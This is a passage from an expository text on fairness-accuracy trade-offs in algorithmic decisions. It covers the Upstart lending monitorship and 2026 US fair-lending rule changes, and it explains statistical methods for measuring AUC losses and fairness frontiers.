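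An agency can fill the gap by investigating some cases at random, just as Google showed some items at random. Another entry in the Algorithm Register describes a Dutch government system that selects some applications with an algorithm and others at random. The staff who review the applications do not know how each one was selected, so the algorithm's choice cannot influence their judgement.

When problems are rare, random checks require many investigations to find a few cases. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations will find about 30 frauds and subject about 970 people to an unnecessary investigation. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants and commits fraud at the same rate, about three of those frauds will come from it, too few to tell whether the agency misses more fraud in one group than in another.

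## A lending audit that turned on how much accuracy may be lost

Upstart runs an online platform that scores applicants for personal loans, which partner banks and investors fund. Its model uses information that most lenders have ignored, such as where an applicant went to college. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that this made loans more expensive for people from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December 2020 it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model as an independent monitor.

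The monitor published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. It found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close stand-in for race or sex, and Upstart adopted nearly all of its recommendations. The exception was a rule for deciding how much accuracy a fairer model may lose, and the monitorship ended without agreement on it.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

When the monitorship began, US regulators recognised two kinds of lending discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means basing a decision on race, sex or another protected trait, or on a close stand-in for one. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than the lender's needs justify. A disparate-impact case asks three questions:

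1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could another model serve that need with a smaller disparity?

A model that meets the third condition is a *less discriminatory alternative*, and a lender that refused to adopt one risked breaking the law. The lender can use race to test and choose between models, but the ban on disparate treatment means race can't be an input.

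Neither courts nor regulators had settled how well the alternative must perform. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, but the US housing department rejected that phrase in 2013 and required only that the alternative could serve the lender's interests.

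### How the monitor searched

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of the four reports, describes the search. The monitor first compared approval rates using the *adverse impact ratio* (AIR), a protected group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants, the AIR is 0.85. For interest rates, the monitor used the *standardised mean difference* (SMD), the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of rates for everyone.

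The monitor looked for alternatives only if a disparity was statistically significant and the AIR was below 0.90 or the SMD above 0.30. An AIR of 1 is demographic parity at the approval threshold, so the monitor was asking for approval rates close to parity, with no adjustment for creditworthiness. Only the approval rate of Black applicants fell short of this standard.

The monitor then used an optimisation program to retrain the model many times, each time with a different subset of its existing variables and adjusted training settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error measure, which covers both defaults and early repayments (a borrower who repays early pays less interest). The formula is confidential, but lower values are better.

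To decide how much extra error to tolerate, the monitor split the data into five parts and tested the existing (baseline) model on each part after training it on the other four. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor treated an alternative model as comparable if its average error was at most 10 points higher than the baseline's. The alternative also could not create a significant disparity for another protected group or predict that group's risk much less accurately.

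Two of the many models it trained show the choice:

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Annual return on the loans | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

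The monitor withheld the exact ratios to protect confidential information, so readers can see Model 2's estimated loss of accuracy but not how much it would have improved fairness. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the search method instead. Nobody observed how either alternative would have performed on new loans.

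### The dispute over uncertainty

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) describes both methods. Upstart tests the baseline and alternative models on the same parts of the data and checks whether the average difference in error is clearly above zero. The monitor checks whether the alternative's average error falls within the likely range of the baseline's average error. The table shows how the two methods can disagree. Its averages match the monitor's figures of 10 and 4.8 points, but the individual errors are invented.

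| Part of the data | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 975 | 5 |
| 2 | 990 | 994 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,034 | 4 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |

The baseline's average has a standard error of 10 points because some parts of the data are harder to predict than others. Those parts are harder for both models, so most of this variation cancels when one model's error is subtracted from the other's, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.4 points. The alternative is therefore comparable by the monitor's method but clearly worse by Upstart's.

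Upstart has the better test of whether the alternative is less accurate. The monitor correctly replies that a real difference may be too small to matter in practice, but a standard error does not show how large a loss matters, because the size of that error depends on how much data the lender has. With 16 times as much data, the tolerated loss would shrink from 10 points to 2.5, which would rule out Model 2 even if both models performed as before. A lender with little data would have to accept larger losses than one with more.

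The monitor also argues that Upstart implicitly accepts any performance within the range when it launches a model. But accepting the risk of a bad result is different from accepting a lower average. For example, a shop owner whose sales vary by 10% from week to week would still object to a permanent 5% drop.

A test on later loans gives the monitor better support. The monitor trained a baseline model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from that period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019. When the monitor split the 2019 loans into five parts, the alternative did better on two of them. An accuracy gap that nearly disappears on new loans is a weak reason to reject a fairer model. However, the test used a simplified model and a single quarter, and the monitor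 had chosen which variables to drop using data that included that quarter.

Upstart typically replaces a model only if the new one lowers the error by at least 1 point, because updates are costly. This suggests that it would consider a loss of 4.8 points worth avoiding, but not a loss of half a point.

The monitor describes other lenders that tolerate larger losses, accepting any alternative model whose KS statistic falls by less than 5%. KS is the largest gap between the true and false positive rates at any threshold. If the scores of borrowers who repay and those who default follow bell curves of equal spread, a 5% fall in KS from 0.40 to 0.38 lowers AUC from about 0.771 to 0.758. That loss, 0.012 before rounding, is about the size of the one that Kallus and Zhou measured on COMPAS. Upstart replies that it depends on outside investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, so a limit that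 suits a traditional bank may not suit it.

#### Could small losses add up?

The monitor's conditions put no limit on the total loss over several updates. If Upstart adopted an alternative that was 4.8 points worse, made it the new baseline and did the same at each of the next four updates, the error would end up 24 points higher than without the fairness searches. Each step would pass the 10-point test, although the monitor would have rejected a 24-point loss in a single step.

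The monitor's method calls for a search only while a group's AIR is below 0.90, so the losses stop once the approval gap is small enough. A lender can also keep the loss below 10 points, however many updates there are, by training the most accurate model it can at each update and measuring the alternative against that model.

#### Would a zero-loss rule exclude every alternative?

The monitor warns that a lender that insists on matching the baseline model's measured accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Developers tune the baseline to do well on one measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse on it. An elaborate search for fairer models could then become what the monitor calls "window-dressing".

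A zero-loss rule would still let a lender adopt a model trained for fairness when that model is the most accurate, which Cruz and Hardt found sometimes happens. But it would rule out every repair that reduces accuracy, even when the loss is tiny and the benefit large.

Upstart says it found an alternative of this kind, which uses adversarial debiasing, a method similar to the adversarial training tried on deepfake detectors. In a joint announcement with the two advocacy groups, Upstart (2024) said its measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. The monitor did not check this claim because the talks had stalled and its work was ending. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use the new method mainly when a group's AIR fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search when it was between 0.80 and 0.90.

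The two sides still disagreed strongly in interviews for American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, saw no sign that bank regulators would accept worse predictions of default, and recalled the careless lending before the subprime mortgage crisis. Stephen Hayes of Relman Colfax said that models can be far off when the economy or the borrowers change, so a lender should not treat half a percentage point in a development test as the difference between profit and loss.

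Upstart also told the magazine that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional one, at interest rates 36% lower. That comparison supports using a better model, but it does not show how much accuracy Upstart would lose by making its model fairer.

### Losses in money and losses in AUC

The monitor estimated profit, while most studies in this field report only AUC or error rates. Its estimates show that a fairer model can benefit one company and cost another money. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its direct income, while the banks and investors would have borne the loss. On $100 million of loans, a return 0.45 percentage points lower is about $450,000 less a year. Upstart could still suffer indirectly if disappointed investors took their money elsewhere.

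If the profit and acceptance figures cover the same applicants, expected profit per loan would fall by about 7% under Model 2 and 21% under Model 4. These estimates assume that the baseline's predictions are exactly right, so they count any disagreement with the baseline as the alternative model's error. The monitor knew that this assumption was false. In a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted them the least. The estimates also leave out income from people whom the models would reject but who would have repaid.

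On past loans, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did, by F1 score. Model 4 did worse, particularly among riskier borrowers. It missed more defaulters, although a larger share of the borrowers it flagged did default. A lender could therefore report no loss from Model 2 if it used the F1 score, and a loss of 3.6% if it estimated profit. Part of that difference may be real, because profit also depends on interest rates and early repayment.

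The monitor published no AUC, but an example shows why AUC is a poor guide to profit. Suppose a lender sorts 1,000 applicants into ten bands of 100 and gives everyone in a band the same score. From safest to riskiest, the bands contain 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 14, 20, 28 and 32 people who would default. The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, so it approves only the first six bands, where fewer than one in ten would default.

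| Ranking | AUC | Defaults among 600 loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.804 | 16 | $440,000 |
| Sixth and seventh bands swapped | 0.796 | 24 | $360,000 |
| Eighth and ninth bands swapped | 0.796 | 16 | $440,000 |

Both swaps lower AUC by 0.008. The first costs the lender 18% of its profit, while the second costs nothing because the lender rejects both bands anyway.

A repair can change the AIR only by moving applicants across the approval threshold. This costs the lender little if those applicants have similar default risks, as in the four replayed programmes. Swapping 100 people with a 9% risk of default for 100 with an 11% risk would cost this lender $20,000, a quarter of the cost of the swap in the table.

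### A frontier for credit scorecards

Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, measure how AUC varies with the AIR for a *scorecard*, a simple model that adds up points for each fact about an applicant. They use 20,000 simulated applicants, each with seven predictive features and one protected trait. About 15% of the applicants default.

Their method relies on *information value*, a standard measure in the credit industry. It sorts people into bins and adds up, over the bins,

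(share of good borrowers − share of bad borrowers) × log(share of good borrowers / share of bad borrowers)

The result is zero if good and bad borrowers have the same score distribution, and it grows as the two distributions separate. The same calculation for two demographic groups measures how strongly the score separates those groups. Sudjianto and Burakov maximise the separation between good and bad borrowers while capping the separation between demographic groups at nine levels between 0.1 and 3, and record the AUC and AIR at each level.

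Standard scorecards on these data had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.84. Under the caps, the first improvements in fairness reduced AUC only a little and later ones reduced it much more, as one would expect from Menon and Williamson's theory. Because the data were simulated, the results demonstrate the method, but the size of the loss may not carry over to real borrowers.

Sudjianto and Burakov expect most lenders to cap demographic information value somewhere between 0.5 and 2, which seems too loose to meet their suggested AIR target of at least 0.8. If the groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread, an information value of 0.5 means their averages are about 0.7 standard deviations apart. A lender that approves 85% of one group would then approve 63% of the other, for an AIR of 0.74. The monitor's SMD limit of 0.30 is much stricter, corresponding to an information value of about 0.09.

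They also adjust the trade-off for uncertainty. For a single feature, they lower its information value for default and raise its information value for the protected trait, each by a multiple of its standard error, then divide the first by the second. If the values are 0.10 and 0.08, with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.008, the plain ratio is 1.25, but the adjusted ratio at the 99% level is 0.074/0.101, or 0.74. In their own example, the size of an applicant's mortgage, the ratio also drops below 1.

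Sudjianto and Burakov count uncertainty against a feature that may separate the groups, while the monitor counts it in favour of an alternative that may be less accurate. Less data therefore makes the feature harder to justify and the alternative easier to justify, which favours fairness in both cases. Upstart's approach instead requires the alternative to match the baseline's accuracy. A ratio of 1 has no special meaning, since there is no reason to value a unit of predictive power the same as a unit of group separation.

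### Unequal accuracy as a disparity

A lender can have an AIR of 1 and still treat one group badly. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, imagine a lender that uses an accurate score for one group and coin flips for another. If half of each group would repay, the lender can approve half of each and achieve an AIR of 1. But it approves everyone who would repay in the first group and only half of those who would repay in the second. It also gives the second group more loans that borrowers cannot repay, which can harm both the borrowers and the lender.

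Caro and colleagues call this *differential validity*. They measure it by comparing approval rates among people who would repay, which is the test for equal opportunity. They argue that it occurs in practice because credit records contain less information about minority applicants. They also argue that US law should count it as a disparity alongside unequal approval rates. In their reading, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act supports this view because its stated purpose is to make credit equally available to all creditworthy customers.

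Reducing one disparity can increase another. Caro and colleagues simulated a lender that considers adding one of 81 new variables, such as records of utility payments. A variable might widen the overall gap in approval rates by 0.5 percentage points but narrow the gap in approval rates among people who would repay by 1.2 points. A regulator who looked only at the overall gap would be suspicious of the variable. A regulator who gave the second gap half the weight of the first would allow it, because half of 1.2 is 0.6, which is more than the 0.5-point increase in the overall gap.

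This argument exposes a weakness in the monitor's search, which worked partly by removing variables. A variable that lowers Black applicants' approval rate may also help identify which of them would repay. One of the monitor's conditions was that an alternative model must not predict risk less accurately for a protected group. But Upstart had replaced its model, so the monitor never checked whether the alternative it favoured met that condition.

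The proposal depends on the outcomes of rejected applicants, which are unknown. A lender could also satisfy it by making predictions less accurate for the better-served group, so a regulator would need to check that predictions for the worse-served group had improved.

### US lending rules in late 2026

The monitor asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on how much accuracy a lender may be expected to give up. In April 2025 an executive order instead told agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the disparate-impact test from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) notes that the regulator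 had never taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

The rule took effect on 21 July. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

A federal regulator applying the new rule would therefore have no reason to ask the question Upstart and the monitor disagreed on. Private lawsuits are unlikely to replace regulators, since Caro and colleagues report that borrowers rarely bring disparate-impact cases over credit and that courts often consider a group-level disparity too abstract to count as an injury. A lender can still search for fairer models voluntarily, as long as it obeys the ban on disparate treatment.

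The legal position could change again. Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the bureau's rule cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under that act.

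The new rule also restricts an approach that avoids changing the model. During the monitorship, Upstart proposed a *special purpose credit program*, which would have offered lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The rule now bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a program. In August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement encouraging these programs, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. A program based on neighbourhood might still be lawful, but a lender would have to show it was not using neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

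## How to estimate and report the trade-off

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about a loss of accuracy that was smaller than the variation between parts of the data. Most studies of fairness and accuracy have the same problem. They often report losses of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC, and many test sets are too small to measure such a change, especially within a small group.

### Sampling error

A test set gives only an estimate of a model's AUC, because a different sample of people would give a different figure. The standard error describes how much the estimate typically varies. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a formula that needs only the AUC, θ, and the numbers of positives and negatives, n₊ and n₋:

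SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊ × n₋)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as θ/(2 − θ) and 2θ²/(1 + θ). The approximation assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, but other shapes gave similar standard errors.

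At an AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the formula gives

SE² = (0.16 + 2.64 + 63.93) / 90,000 = 0.00074

so the standard error is about 0.027. Other sample sizes give:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at AUC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.009 |

The scarce positives cause most of the error in the estimate, so having ten times as many negatives reduces it very little. A study with 9,100 test cases, 100 of them positive, can therefore be about as imprecise as one with 1,000 cases and the same number of positives.

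Errors of this size can make a model look unfair when it isn't. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.80 in two groups, and the test data contain 100 positives and 900 negatives from one group and 20 positives and 180 negatives from the other. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(0.027² + 0.061²), or 0.067. The signed difference averages zero, but most studies report the absolute difference, which averages about 0.05 here even though the model is equally accurate for both groups. With the same numbers of cases, the result for the gap between the two xAUCs is nearly the same.

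Comparing more groups widens the AUC gap that sampling error alone can produce. If six groups had identical true AUCs, and each had 20 positives and 180 negatives, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 0.15 on average. Several of the deepfake studies compared six or more groups. An office that tries to close such a gap may reduce accuracy without improving fairness.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

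The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint is the difference between two AUCs, and measuring it takes even more data if each model is tested on separate cases. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, for an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test, distinguishing an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 takes 176 positives and 176 negatives per model. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 takes about 12,000 of each per model.

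Fairness studies can do much better because they usually test both models on the same people. As in the Upstart example, most of the error that the two models share disappears from the difference. With r for the correlation between the two estimates,

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

Suppose a fairness penalty lowers AUC by 0.02, and each model's AUC has a standard error of 0.027. If the evaluator ignores the fact that both models were scored on the same test cases, the difference has a standard error of 0.039, and the loss looks like noise. If the correlation between the two AUC estimates is 0.95, which is plausible when one model is a slightly altered version of the other, the standard error of the difference is only 0.009, and the loss is more than twice its standard error. Ignoring the pairing therefore tends to hide the loss in AUC caused by the fairness penalty.

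Hanley and McNeil warn that their sample sizes do not apply to paired comparisons. A 1983 article, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves derived from the same cases*, provides a table for estimating the correlation, but it assumes bell-shaped distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed that assumption. Their test works as follows:

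1. For each positive, find the share of negatives that it outscores under each model, and subtract one share from the other.
2. For each negative, find the share of positives that outscore it under each model, and subtract in the same way.
3. Divide the variance of the positives' differences by the number of positives, and the variance of the negatives' differences by the number of negatives. The sum is the squared standard error of the difference in AUC.

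The eight claims from the first worked example show the arithmetic, although the test is not meant for so few cases. Adding 0.15 to every B score raised AUC by 1/16, or 0.063. One fraudulent claim went from outscoring three of the four honest claims to outscoring all four, a difference of 0.25, and the difference for the other three was zero. The variance of these four differences is 0.0156, and dividing by four gives 0.0039. The honest claims add another 0.0039, so the standard error is √0.0078, or 0.088. The gain is smaller than its standard error, so eight claims are too few to show that the repair would work on new claims.

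A *paired bootstrap* also works for measures that DeLong's test does not cover, such as precision at k or the xAUC gap. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, evaluates both models on this new sample, and records the difference between their results. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If some people appear in several records, the evaluator should resample people, not records. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) describes free software that includes tests for both total and partial AUC.

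A loss that is not statistically significant may still be real, so an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, say 0.01, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a paired standard error of 0.009, the interval extends about 0.017 on either side of the estimate, so 100 positives are normally too few to rule out a loss of 0.01. Even if the measured loss were zero, the evaluator would need nearly three times as many.

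### An interval around the best attainable curve

These tests compare two particular models, but the AUC cost is defined by the best models available, which an office can only approximate. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) estimates the smallest gap attainable at each level of accuracy, and how uncertain that estimate is. It uses accuracy at a threshold, not AUC.

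The first step is to train one neural network for all values of λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The network takes λ as an extra input, and training repeatedly draws a new λ at random, so the network learns to adjust its predictions to the value it is given. After training, changing λ traces the whole trade-off curve. Training took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 models that a conventional method would train separately.

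They then test the network on calibration data held out from training, which make up a tenth of the data in their main experiments. For each λ, they use these data to compute an interval for accuracy and another for the gap. The simplest interval for accuracy is the measured accuracy plus or minus √(ln(2/α)/2n), where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true accuracy. At 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.4 points with 10,000.

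Suppose that at one value of λ the interval for accuracy is 82–86% and the interval for the gap is 3–9 points. If both intervals are right, there is a model with at least 82% accuracy and a gap of at most 9 points, so the smallest attainable gap at 82% accuracy is at most 9 points. This upper limit is valid even if the network is badly trained, though bad training makes it less useful.

The lower limit is harder to establish because another model might have a smaller gap than the network. At 86% accuracy, the smallest attainable gap is at least 3 points minus Δ, where Δ is how far the network's gap exceeds that smallest one. Δ is unknown, so Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training two ordinary models, each with a randomly chosen λ, and taking the largest amount by which either one beats the network. If neither does, they set Δ to zero. This adjustment changed the lower limit on only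 two of their 12 curves, but training two extra models can't rule out that a better one exists.

A rival method is *suboptimal* if its measured gap exceeds the upper limit for its accuracy. In the example, a rival with 82% accuracy and a gap of 15 points would be suboptimal, while one with a gap of 7 points might not be. On data covering incomes, COMPAS, celebrity photographs and online comments, 45% of the results from adversarial training were suboptimal, compared with 35% from a post-processing method, 21% from a method that imposes constraints during training, and 2% from ordinary penalised networks trained one at a time. A new method can therefore look impressive simply because its developers compared it with adversarial training.

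The 35% for post-processing does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's argument for starting from the most accurate scores available, because Taufiq and colleagues tested one post-processing method and did not search thousands of models for the best scores to adjust.

The intervals also prevent false alarms. When Taufiq and colleagues tested a single COMPAS model on two samples, one curve looked worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%. This difference was due to chance, since the model was the same. Both curves were within the intervals, so the intervals gave no reason to conclude that one was worse.

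The guarantee applies to one point at a time. If an office draws 95% intervals at 40 values of λ, up to two of them could miss the true value on average. Setting aside calibration data also leaves less for training, which is a serious problem for small datasets. But the argument for the upper limit is not specific to accuracy, so an office could use a lower confidence limit for AUC and an upper one for the xAUC gap.

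### How limited data shift the balance

Limited data make the frontier harder to estimate precisely, and Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) prove in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that limited data can also change how a model's errors fall on each group. They study linear models that must use one formula for two groups, as US lending law is commonly understood to require. They measure accuracy by squared prediction error and fairness by the difference between the groups' errors. The designer chooses how much weight to give each group, and each choice corresponds to a point on the frontier.

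Suppose the designer weights two groups equally and aims for errors of 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B. A model fitted to limited data might instead have errors of 0.23 and 0.28. The average error rises only from 0.250 to 0.255, but A's error is 0.03 higher than intended and B's is 0.02 lower. The gap halves, so the model looks fairer than the designer intended. A report that gave only average accuracy and the gap would leave out the increase in A's error.

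Part of the loss comes from uncertainty about how features predict the outcome in each group. A second part arises when the designer must also estimate how the features are distributed, and it grows as the true formulas linking features to the outcome differ more between groups. A lender can reduce this second part by estimating the feature distribution from all applicants, including those whose repayment it never observed.

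These results also show how to divide a data-collection budget. Suppose the expected loss is 4/n_A + 1/n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of cases collected from each group. With 900 cases, the best division is 600 from A and 300 from B, for a loss of 0.0100. An even split gives 0.0111, and sampling in proportion to a population that is 90% A gives 0.0160. In general, the larger sample should come from the group with more weight, noisier outcomes or more variable features. But if the groups differ greatly and the designer has no other information on their features, the samples should be closer to equal.

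Fallah and colleagues also bound the error along the entire frontier at once, which the intervals of Taufiq and colleagues do not. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. The results of Fallah and colleagues extend approximately to logistic regression but not to AUC.

### Estimating the limit from soft labels

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best possible frontier without training any fair models. The method needs only each case's group and its *soft label*, the probability that the case is positive (η in the earlier theory). For example, if seven of ten people who look at a photograph say it shows a cat, the soft label is 0.7.

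The best unconstrained rule selects every case whose soft label is at least 0.5. Its probability of error on a case with soft label c is the smaller of c and 1 − c, and the average of these probabilities over all cases is the lowest possible error rate. For demographic parity, the best rule raises one group's threshold and lowers the other's, each by λ/(2π), where π is that group's own share of the population. With groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4.

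Suppose group A has soft labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.2, and group B has 0.8, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1.

| | Threshold 0.5 for both | Thresholds 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Selected from B | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Expected error | 26.25% | 28.75% |

Closing the gap lowers accuracy by at least 2.5 percentage points, however good the model is. If the eight cases represent a large population, sorting by the same soft labels gives an AUC of 0.809 and percentile ranking within groups gives 0.781, so exact demographic parity lowers AUC by 0.028.

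Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds on one part of the data and measure error and fairness on the rest, so that the same chance features do not influence both steps. Their algorithm then searches for values of λ that reach different levels of fairness. They point out that their guarantees assume λ is fixed in advance, while the search chooses it from the data. Fixing a list of values beforehand would solve this.

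They tested the method on simulated data, images labelled by many people, and the Adult income data, and averaged the results over five runs. The method estimates a lower limit on error, and its estimates were below the errors of the trained models they compared it with. MIFPO, another estimation method, gave even lower estimates, but it calculates a different bound that real models may be unable to reach.

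Good soft labels are rare outside image and text data. A borrower either defaults or does not, so nobody can observe a 30% chance of default. For the Adult dataset, Sharma and colleagues had to use probabilities from a logistic regression, and a better model could show that the supposed limit is wrong. Overconfident probabilities are a particular problem because they make the estimated error too low. If a case truly has a 70% chance of being positive but the model puts it at 90%, the estimated error is 10% instead of 30%. Soft labels learned from biased records also reproduce the bias. Finally, the thresholds are usable only if the office may treat groups differently.

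### How a frontier can mislead

#### Choosing on the test data

Many curves look better than they should because the researchers chose λ, or the models to plot, after seeing the test results. Suppose 20 models have the same true AUC, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.027. If the correlation between any two estimates is 0.9, the highest of the 20 estimates will exceed the true AUC by about 0.016 on average. That is as large as many reported accuracy losses from fairness constraints. Similarly, if researchers choose the model with the smallest measured fairness gap, its gap will tend to look smaller than it is.

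Showing only the best points repeats the error along the whole curve, since each of those points was probably selected partly by luck. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) builds fair classifiers from the predictions of language models, including GPT-4o, whose internal workings are not public. It more safely uses validation data to decide which models to keep. A point that was best on the validation data may be worse than its neighbour on the test data, but the plot should still include it.

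#### A weak baseline

As in the deepfake tests, a poor unconstrained model makes the accuracy lost to fairness look smaller than it is. In the plots of Sharma and colleagues, many methods had errors well above the estimated minimum even without a fairness constraint. Because their curves started from these high errors, the distance along a curve did not measure the accuracy lost to fairness. Tuning the constrained and unconstrained models with the same search helps, as does Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing.

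Evaluations should also compare fairness methods with a simple baseline. Xian and colleagues used a mixture of the ordinary model and one that always predicts the more common outcome. Suppose the ordinary model has 84% accuracy and a gap of 20 points between groups, while the constant prediction has 70% accuracy and no gap. Using each for a random half of people gives 77% accuracy and a gap of 10 points. A fairness method that cannot beat this mixture is no better than ignoring the model for some people at random.

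#### One random seed

Training usually involves random choices, such as a network's initial state or the cases each decision tree sees. A number called the *seed* determines these choices. Porter and Mohler (2022), in *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*, repeated their training with 200 seeds to forecast which people on parole would be arrested again. Among people with average forecasts above 50%, each person's highest and lowest forecasts differed by an average of more than 7 percentage points for men and more than 10 for women. Someone just above the threshold under one seed could therefore be below it under another.

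If each model's AUC varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between one run of an ordinary model and one run of a fair model has a standard error of 0.007 from the seeds alone. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces this to 0.002. But as in the hospital study, more runs do not reduce the sampling error, so a study also needs a confidence interval computed by resampling people.

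#### A gap without the levels

The deepfake detector that called every image fake had no gap in false positive rates between groups. In the parole contest that Porter and Mohler entered, some teams eliminated the gap by flagging nobody.

### Single-number summaries

Combining accuracy and fairness into one score makes methods easy to rank. Xian and colleagues introduced the *area under the trade-off curve* to compare up to 24 combinations of model, method and data on each dataset. The curve shows the best accuracy available at each permitted gap. The measure is the area between that curve and the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, rescaled so that a perfect method scores 1.

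As a simple example, suppose permitted gaps run from 0 to 100 points and a constant prediction is 70% accurate. Method P reaches 80% accuracy with a gap of 2 points and does no better when larger gaps are permitted. Method Q is 72% accurate until the permitted gap reaches 20 points, and 84% accurate after that.

| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a gap of at most 5 points | 80% | 72% |
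| Accuracy with a gap of at most 30 points | 80% | 84% |
| Area under the trade-off curve | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Q scores higher, but P is much better for an office that can allow a gap of only 5 points. Most of Q's area comes from gaps that few offices would accept. Because high accuracy alone can produce a high score, Xian and colleagues use a refined version that gives more weight to small gaps. An office that knows its limit would do better to compare accuracy at that limit.

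#### The parole contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a public contest to forecast new arrests among people on parole in Georgia. More than 70 teams took part. Some prizes were for accuracy alone, and others for the highest value of

(1 − mean squared error) × (1 − difference in false positive rates)

The difference was between Black and white people, and a forecast of at least 50% counted as predicting an arrest. The agency chose false positives because wrongly rating people as high-risk can lead to excessive supervision, which can harm them.

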